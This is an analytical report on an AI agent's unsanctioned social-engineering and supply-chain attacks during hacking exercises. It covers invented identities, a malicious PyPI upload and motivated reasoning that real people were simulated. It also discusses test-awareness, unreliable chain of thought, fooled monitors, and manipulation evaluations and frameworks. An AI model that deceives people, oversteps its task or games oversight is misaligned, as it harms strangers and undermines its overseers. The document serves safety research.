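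Anthropic had found much the same in September, when it assessed four other incidents. In one of them, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Anthropic restarted the model from points in that run with clearer signs that the internet was real. Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Several times during the original run, it had noticed signs that it was online and reasoned that they made no difference to whether its plan would succeed. It seems to have been indifferent to whether the internet was real, rather than sincerely mistaken about it.

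Opus 4.7 behaved differently in another of these incidents. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Facts about a situation can evidently restrain some models, so it is more informative that they did not restrain Mythos 5.

### Bad reasons for thinking people were simulated

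When AISI's researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often replied that they were simulated and gave reasons. The researchers identified 15 kinds of reason that they considered clearly invalid, including these:

| Reason for thinking the maintainer was simulated | Share of answers | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant | 90% | Many human developers use such assistants |
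| Machines in the practice network looked up common services such as GitHub | 86% | The lookups had no particular connection to the maintainer |
| The maintainer's profile invited feedback or contributions | 49% | Developers often do this |
| The exercise must have a solution | 34% | This assumes that attacking the maintainer was the solution |
| The project matched the theme of the exercise | 21% | The agent had found the project by searching for that theme |
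| The date was 2026 | 12% | It was 2026 |

Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", and think the likely motive was to complete the task. All the invalid reasons they found supported the conclusion that permitted the attack, whereas careless errors should support both conclusions. Lack of ability doesn't explain the errors either, because Mythos 5 made more of them than less capable Anthropic models did. It also called the maintainer simulated more often as an attack went on. Another model reviewed what Mythos 5 had observed in 25 of these attacks. It judged that the new evidence counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 attacks, and supported a link in only one.

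The one-sidedness may be slightly exaggerated, because the maintainer was real and people tend to examine a bad argument less closely when its conclusion is true. This is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. When the researchers had the models investigate with simulated tools, Mythos 5 also never concluded that the maintainer was real, while the other models did in most runs.

The AI tools in the maintainer's profile suggested a way to approach them and gave the agent a reason to think that nobody would be hurt. Learning more about a person therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will treat them with more care. Mythos 5 often took further details as evidence that the person was bait.

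### Would it happen outside a hacking exercise?

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, has suggested that habits from training on hacking challenges could explain such behaviour. The designers of these challenges plant nearly everything in them, and there is always a solution. A model that has solved many of them might treat a stranger's profile as one more clue. Several of Mythos 5's reasons fit this well, especially the claim that the exercise must be solvable. If Schulman is right, the fourth premise holds for other hacking exercises but perhaps for little else.

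The behaviour also occurs in other hacking exercises. In AISI's 100 simulated challenges, each model started from a record of many hours of failed attempts, and most models sometimes attacked an outsider.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it stopped short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harm or the limits of the task |
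| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harm or the limits of the task |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harm or the limits of the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harm or the limits of the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harm or the limits of the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because three-quarters of its runs ended early when its reasoning grew too long. According to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), GPT-6 Astra also created fake identities, so models from more than one developer do this.

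These experiments counted deception and malicious code, not tailoring. A model that used the same fake identity in all 100 challenges would score as badly as one that made a new one for each maintainer. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that agents deceive people unasked in hacking exercises than that they adapt the deception to the person.

These results also don't extend beyond hacking, as Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything. Two cases give some reason to doubt this. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 reasoned its way into price-fixing in a simulated business after earlier calling the practice unethical, so biased reasoning is not confined to hacking. The agent that published a personalised attack on a matplotlib maintainer was contributing code rather than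 playing a hacking game, though outsiders don't know what its instructions were.

The two organisations also differ on whether training encourages the bias. AISI's researchers suspect that training may favour models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish a task. Anthropic found biased reasoning in its training runs, but it did not become more frequent as training went on, which suggests that the training did not directly reward it. Anthropic found no single root cause. Schulman's suggestion doesn't depend on which organisation is right, since a model could reason soundly about real challenges and still learn from them that everything in a challenge is a clue.

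This evidence supports the fourth premise well for hacking exercises, but the premise is only plausible elsewhere. That is enough to conclude that the behaviour is worth tracking, because an agent can create a false identity with almost no effort and a stranger bears the harm.

### Why newer models did better

On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of the July incident. Both found that newer Anthropic models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but according to XenoSpectrum, they disagreed about why. Anthropic suggested that better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI could not rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised that they were being tested.

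AISI's doubt comes from what the models wrote. In the 100 simulated challenges, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while newer Anthropic models did so much more often. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers mentioned an alignment test, again well below the rate for the newer models. Because the newer models mentioned a test more often and also attacked less, comparing the released models can't separate the two explanations.

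In work published in September, Anthropic added more alignment exercises to a model's training, and biased reasoning fell on an evaluation that the training had not used. This is good evidence that training can reduce the bias. But the evaluation measured reasoning rather than attacks on people, and alignment exercises could also teach a model to recognise when someone is testing its conduct.

The size of the improvement depends heavily on the test. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 almost never delivered malicious code in AISI's 100 challenges. When Anthropic recreated the PyPI incident, both took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. They also frequently continued the attack in AISI's replay of the July incident. One likely reason is that the replay put each model in the middle of an attack that Mythos 5 had begun, and the newer models may have become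 better at not starting an attack than at stopping one. XenoSpectrum summarises a related finding that models that recognised the harm early attacked less, but almost never stopped once an attack was under way.

Models' awareness that they are being tested can distort these rates in either direction. In Anthropic's recreation, the newer models did harm only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the 30% rate may overstate the harm they would do to real people. The near-zero rates in AISI's challenges may understate it if the models behaved better because they suspected a test. GPT-6 Astra's results are hard to interpret. It stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it still attacked in about a third of those runs. It may have thought the attack was harmless for that reason, although the target was outside its instructions either way.

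Both explanations are probably partly right. Anthropic's training experiment makes it likely that some of the improvement is real, but nobody has shown how much of the fall in attacks is due to real improvement.

### How far written reasoning can be trusted

Nearly everything known about the agent's motives comes from its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. AISI's researchers say they could not have understood the incident without this reasoning, but warn that they have no clear way to verify it.

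In July, Anthropic said that its models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. By September, it thought it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the PyPI run without the surrounding context, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer. Measurements of the model's internal activity suggested that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it, though Anthropic considers that evidence weak.

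Training can make written reasoning less reliable. If developers reward or penalise a model for what it writes in its reasoning, it may learn to write acceptable reasoning without changing what it does. Bronson Schoen of the AI safety group Apollo discusses this possibility in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution, *RL's a Hell of a Drug*. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic accidentally rewarded or penalised written reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, a related model. Models can also produce more text than anyone could read. Schoen cites a cyber evaluation in which one attempt produced roughly 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

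Automated monitors can also be misled. Anthropic tested monitors that review a model's reasoning after the fact for sabotage or recklessness. These monitors would have missed the PyPI incident because they accepted the model's claim that its environment was simulated.

Evaluation awareness is a further problem because newer Anthropic models suspected they were being tested much more often than Mythos 5 did. If a model usually suspects a test, its good behaviour reveals little about what it would do unobserved, and it may write its reasoning with a reader in mind. A model that stops mentioning this suspicion may still have it.

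Some parts of the reasoning still deserve more trust than others. When an agent writes that it will post an endorsement later so that it looks independent, and then does so, its action confirms the plan, and the agent gains nothing by admitting the trick. A statement that the maintainer is simulated deserves less trust, because no action confirms it and it excuses everything the agent does next. Publishing the agent's reasoning from just before the Danish sign-off would therefore help most if that reasoning contained a plan, such as using Danish to seem friendly. If it didn't mention Danish, the choice could still have been either a habit or an unstated tactic.

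### Changing one fact about the target

A swap test, which changes one fact about the agent's target and observes how the agent responds, could avoid much of this uncertainty. Järviniemi and colleagues already changed facts about the maintainer in their replay, but they measured whether the agent attacked, not how it addressed the maintainer. Their method would also work for a swap test.

Suppose that the simulated maintainer's profile gives their home as Aarhus and their first language as Danish. In the other version, it gives Porto and Portuguese. The project, its code and everything the maintainer has posted, all in English, stay the same. The outcome is how often the agent uses Danish:

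swap effect = share of runs with Danish when the maintainer is Danish − share of runs with Danish when the maintainer is Portuguese

If the shares were 20% and 2%, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with about 50 runs per version that reached the stage of writing to the maintainer. That is practical, since AISI's replay used 225 runs per model.

A second pair of versions would change only the maintainer's background, say from a schoolteacher to an amateur radio operator. The false user who praises the software might change from a fellow teacher to a fellow radio enthusiast. After any direct mention of the maintainer's background is removed, raters could guess which version each message was written for. If they were right about half the time, the agent had not adapted to the background in any way they could see.

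The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Only the language changes | Only the background changes | Further prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target modelling in service of a goal | The agent's language follows, at least where it might help | The false user's identity follows | Tailoring fades in messages where it can't help |
| Habit of replying in a person's language | Little effect while the maintainer writes in English, a large one if they write in Danish | No effect | The habit also appears in routine messages that ask for nothing |
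| Imitation of familiar phishing | Names and greetings change, the plan doesn't | Much the same false user each time | The same plan appears with many different targets |
| Role-play in a supposed simulation | The agent's language follows | The false user's identity follows | The deception stops once the people are clearly real |
| Habits from hacking challenges | Little effect | An effect only if the background suggests a technical way in | The deception disappears when an ordinary task meets the same obstacle |

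Swapping profiles can't by itself separate role-play from earnest target modelling, because both predict that the agent's approach will change with the person. Researchers would have to combine the swaps with AISI's clarifications that the people are real. To test Schulman's suggestion, they would also need a task that involves no hacking, such as getting an unresponsive maintainer to accept a legitimate code change. They should check that changing the profile doesn't also change how often the agent suspects it is being tested.

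Imitation is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, because a model that has read many well-tailored phishing emails could imitate their tailoring. The best test would change facts about the target so that the familiar approach fails. Suppose the maintainer has written that they distrust praise from new accounts. An agent that was modelling this maintainer would try a different approach, while one following a pattern would probably still invent an admirer.

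## How developers and governments test for manipulation

Most tests by developers and governments measure whether a model can change what real people think or do, whether it can get something out of a simulated victim, or whether it will try to persuade anyone at all. These are simpler questions than whether an agent adapts its approach to one person. Researchers usually tell the model to persuade, deceive or defraud someone, so the results show little about whether it would tailor its approach without being told to.

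### Success with real people

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind tested its Gemini 3 Pro model on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The paper defines manipulation as influence that gets around a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting facts. Rational persuasion, by contrast, offers evidence that the person can examine and reject.

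Each participant considered a public policy, two investment funds or two health supplements, and rated their view from 0 to 100. They then either read a set of cards that favoured one side or chatted for at least five exchanges with the model, which had a hidden goal of arguing for one side. In one version of the chat, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics. In the other, they didn't mention such tactics and told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation.

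Afterwards, participants rated their view again and made choices that seemed to have real consequences. For example, they could sign a petition, or give up part of a bonus to support a campaign group, invest in their chosen fund or try their chosen supplement. The researchers had invented the groups, funds and supplements.

The paper reports odds ratios, but its counts also give the share of people who changed sides among those who started out opposed to the model or the cards:

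| Topic | Cards | Model not told to manipulate | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The effects on behaviour were smaller. In the finance studies, 52% of people who read the cards invested some of their bonus, compared with 60% and 62% of those who chatted with the two versions of the model. In the policy studies, donations rose from 12% to 15% with either version, which could be chance.

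In the policy chats, telling the model to manipulate raised the share of replies that contained at least one of eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency, from 8.8% to 30.3%. But the model changed people's minds about equally often with or without that instruction. People changed their views less in chats that contained appeals to fear or guilt. These tactics may have put people off, or the model may have used them mostly on people who were already resisting.

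The counts of manipulative tactics are rough because another model made them. That model was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on a set of difficult ones.

Results from one country were a poor guide to results in another. Of 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the US, 22 showed a significant difference. Results on one of the three topics also didn't predict results on the others well.

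The health cards were unusually persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues suggest they may have been more appealing because they were presented as reviews from a focus group, while the finance cards cited analysts and the policy cards summarised search results. If so, a few invented testimonials did about as well as a conversation with the model when it had not been instructed to manipulate. The false reviewer in the July test relied on the same kind of endorsement.

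The participants had agreed to take part in a study and risked only a few dollars. This could have made them more careful than usual, because they expected a trick, or less careful, because they trusted the researchers. They also couldn't leave the browser window to check anything, which removed one of people's best defences. Because the control group read cards instead of chatting, the test can't separate the model's skill from the effect of having a conversation. The researchers didn't give the model a profile of the participant and left highly personalised manipulation to future work.

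### Success against simulated victims

Researchers can avoid the ethical limits on deceiving people by having a model play the victim. In *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations* (Kumarage, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), one model posed as a recruiter, a journalist or a funding agency on a professional network and tried to obtain personal information, financial details or intellectual property. Another model played a victim with an assigned personality trait, such as high agreeableness or low conscientiousness.

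The researchers generated 900 malicious conversations and 450 harmless ones. Two people and a model scored each malicious conversation as unsuccessful, partly successful or highly successful. An attacker that had won the victim's trust but not yet obtained the information could count as partly successful. The three scorers agreed well (a kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

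Highly agreeable victims tended to give the attacker what it requested, and so did highly conscientious ones, especially when the attacker posed as a funding agency. Victims low in agreeableness disclosed less but often came to trust the attacker somewhat. The partly successful attacks were the hardest for existing detection systems to recognise, because the attacker had not yet requested anything sensitive.

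Kumarage and colleagues argue that the simulation is realistic because these patterns match research on people, but this is weak support. Their review of earlier work links low conscientiousness to falling for phishing, while their simulation linked high conscientiousness to it, and they cite other research that agrees with the simulation. If published research supports both results, matching some of it doesn't show that the simulation is accurate. The patterns may also match because a model told to play an agreeable person reproduces descriptions of agreeable people from its training data.

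The attacker could adapt to the victim's replies but had no description of the victim's personality, so the experiment measured which simulated victims were vulnerable, not how much tailoring helped.

Google DeepMind compared simulated people with real ones more directly. When a model played the participant in the policy conversations, Gemini used manipulative tactics in 64.5% of its replies if told to manipulate and 22.3% if not. Both rates were more than twice those with real people. Akbulut and colleagues think real and simulated participants probably behaved differently. They could also prompt Gemini more aggressively when no real person was involved, so the simulated participants may not account for the whole gap.

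Some tests also use a model to score the results. In *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (2025), a judge model reads a simulated conversation and rates the persuader's effectiveness on a five-point scale. If the judge and the simulated victim make the same error about what convinces people, the scores will look consistent but be wrong.

### Willingness to try

In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) introduced the Attempt to Persuade Eval, which measures whether a model will try to persuade someone, whether or not it succeeds, since a message that fails with one person may work on another. They wrote 100 statements in each of six categories, from harmless facts to clear incitement of serious crimes. They told the model being tested to persuade a user of each statement, and OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user, who strongly disagreed.

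Each conversation lasted three rounds. One model identified refusals, and a second classified whether each remaining reply was an attempt to persuade. On a sample of replies, the second model's classifications matched the majority of three human raters 84% of the time.

Every model tried to persuade on harmless topics. On the most harmful ones, GPT-4o tried in most cases, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in about 30%, and OpenAI's o3 almost never. GPT-4o refused all 100 requests for direct help with the harmful acts, yet it tried to persuade someone else to commit them in 59 of 100 cases. These models are now out of date, but other models may have the same gap in their safety training.

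The results depend somewhat on which model plays the user. When Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced GPT-4o in that role, GPT-4o's refusals on the most harmful topics fell from 28% to 19%. Fine-tuning (training a finished model further on new examples) had a much larger effect. After fine-tuning to remove its safeguards, GPT-4o tried to persuade the user in 93% to 100% of cases, depending on the type of harm.

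The test measures whether a model obeys harmful instructions. A model that refuses them all might still deceive someone unprompted during a long task if deception seemed useful. Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that persuasion could emerge covertly and that their test doesn't cover this.

### Agents with tools

Government bodies have started to test what models do with tools as well as what they write in a chat. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an exercise by institutes from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK, together with the European Commission. One part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The institutes gave two unnamed models 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu.

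About half of the tasks involved fraud. Some were direct requests to commit a crime, such as inventing an identity and using it to apply for a US Social Security number. Kenya contributed ten tasks on subjects such as phishing and impersonation. In other tasks, the request was harmless, but a file or web page contained a planted instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. All the tools were simulated. An agent passed if it refused the criminal request or did the harmless task without following the planted instruction.

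The larger model passed 46% of tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. Even the best combinations of model and risk reached only 60% to 70%, compared with about 99% in an earlier exercise that used conversations. This suggests that safe behaviour in a chat doesn't reliably carry over to tasks that involve tools. But the two exercises used different models and tasks, and agents could also fail by refusing a harmless request or, in some tasks, by using a tool incorrectly.

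The larger model did somewhat better in English than in other languages, but neither the risk of fraud nor the overall results varied consistently by language. The exercise changed the language of the task and the tools, but didn't measure whether an agent would choose a victim's language to gain their trust.

Language mattered more for the scoring. Two other models judged the agents' behaviour, and their judgments differed from those of human reviewers on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. Disagreements were most common in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. An institute that relied on these judges would get its least reliable results in the languages where it had the fewest other ways to check them.

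Some agents noticed that the tools were simulated. One created the false identity for the Social Security application but described the task as an exercise and advised using such simulations "responsibly and ethically". Testers can't tell from this response whether the agent would have refused a real request.

### Which frameworks cover persuasion

Large developers publish frameworks that describe the dangerous abilities they test for and what they do if a model has them. The beta version of OpenAI's framework listed persuasion as one of four tracked risks, but OpenAI removed it in the April 2025 version.

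OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks an ability only if the risk it poses meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route to harm, a way to measure the ability, and the potential for severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be new compared with what people could do in 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI says persuasion doesn't fit the criteria, but doesn't specify which ones it fails.

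OpenAI still restricts persuasion in other ways, including through rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse, according to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The company was still applying the framework in September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* the first model to reach the framework's highest threshold for cybersecurity. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promises to revise the framework but doesn't mention persuasion.

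In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. It covers models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. Google published the first results of its Gemini 3 Pro manipulation tests in that model's safety documents. Anthropic's 2024 policy acknowledged the risks of highly persuasive models but made no commitments about them, because the company thought the ability was not yet well enough understood.

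The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess. The Code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a framework, separate from its Preparedness Framework, explaining how its practices fit the Code and a California law. If OpenAI follows the Code in full, it has to assess harmful manipulation, which the Preparedness Framework leaves out.

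Akbulut and colleagues point out that the Act and the Code define manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. The Act bans certain manipulative techniques only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A developer that looked only at outcomes could overlook the failed July attempt. Google's researchers also count an attempt to manipulate as a harm in itself, because it is meant to bypass the target's judgement.

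### Should developers track it?

The strongest reason to leave persuasion out is that its harms are usually gradual and spread across many people. Estonia's €29 million in fraud losses is thousands of times smaller than OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. Many such losses could add up to that amount, but slowly enough that banks and police could respond. OpenAI argues that many of the problems need solutions across society, such as ways to trace where content came from. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, quoted in Fortune (2025), suggested that OpenAI may now see persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

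A single threshold for persuasion is also hard to set. Google's results differed by topic and country, and the ability to persuade can also be used to help someone quit smoking.

The argument that AI persuasion is nothing new is weaker. Under OpenAI's criterion, a harm counts as new if AI makes it much cheaper to cause, and the tailored emails in the Braunschweig experiment cost about three cents each.

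In his post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had removed persuasion even from its list of risks that need more research. He considered the inclusion of persuasion a strength of the earlier version and thought other developers should have copied it. He also called it "doomed" to defend only against dangers one can describe in detail, though he was arguing mainly about autonomous systems.

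OpenAI has to measure the abilities it tracks before it releases a major model, and it has to publish the results. Tracking persuasion would therefore make a sudden increase in persuasiveness harder to miss.

Much of this dispute concerns large-scale persuasion. The July agent needed to persuade only one maintainer, and the damage would have come from the code that maintainer accepted. OpenAI's framework partly covers this under "Long-range Autonomy", the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack without human direction, "including successful social engineering attacks when needed". But OpenAI treats this as a research category, so the testing requirements for tracked risks don't apply. The case for testing social engineering as part of cybersecurity and autonomy is stronger than the case for a single threshold covering every kind of persuasion.

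### Which tests would have revealed the July behaviour?

The tests described here probably wouldn't have revealed this behavior, even if testers had run them on Mythos 5 beforehand, because none of them gave an agent a task unrelated to persuasion, blocked the obvious way to complete it, and left a person the agent could deceive.

| Test | What the researchers told the model to do | Why it would probably miss the July behaviour |
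|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's human studies | Change a participant's mind | Persuasion was already the goal |
| Kumarage and colleagues' simulated victims | Get information under a false role | Deception was part of the task |
| Attempt to Persuade Eval | Persuade a user of a statement | A model could pass by refusing the instruction |
| Joint exercise, fraud tasks | Commit fraud, or do a harmless task despite a planted instruction | The harmful idea came from the user or the planted text |

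Google's second version of the chat gave the most reason for concern, because the model used some manipulative tactics when its only goal was to persuade.

Some of the joint exercise's tasks on sensitive information had a more suitable structure, in which the request was harmless but the agent could carry it out unsafely. In one, the agent had to post tweets from a file in which one tweet contained a password. A swap test with a legitimate code change and an unresponsive maintainer would apply the same structure to social engineering. Testers could see whether the agent waits, asks the user what to do or invents a second person to support the change.

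Such a test would need many long runs. In July, only one of Mythos 5's 43 runs, which lasted 34 hours, included the campaign to win over a maintainer. If that was the true rate, testers would need about 98 runs for a 90% chance of seeing it at least once. At the 60% rate in AISI's later simulated challenges, five runs would give testers a 99% chance of exposing an attack. But AISI designed those challenges after it knew what to look for.

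Results would also depend on the scoring. In the joint exercise, some agents began a malicious task, then paused to ask for clarification. Human reviewers failed them for starting, but some judge models passed them because they hadn't finished. Such a judge might also have passed the July agent, because the maintainer refused its code.
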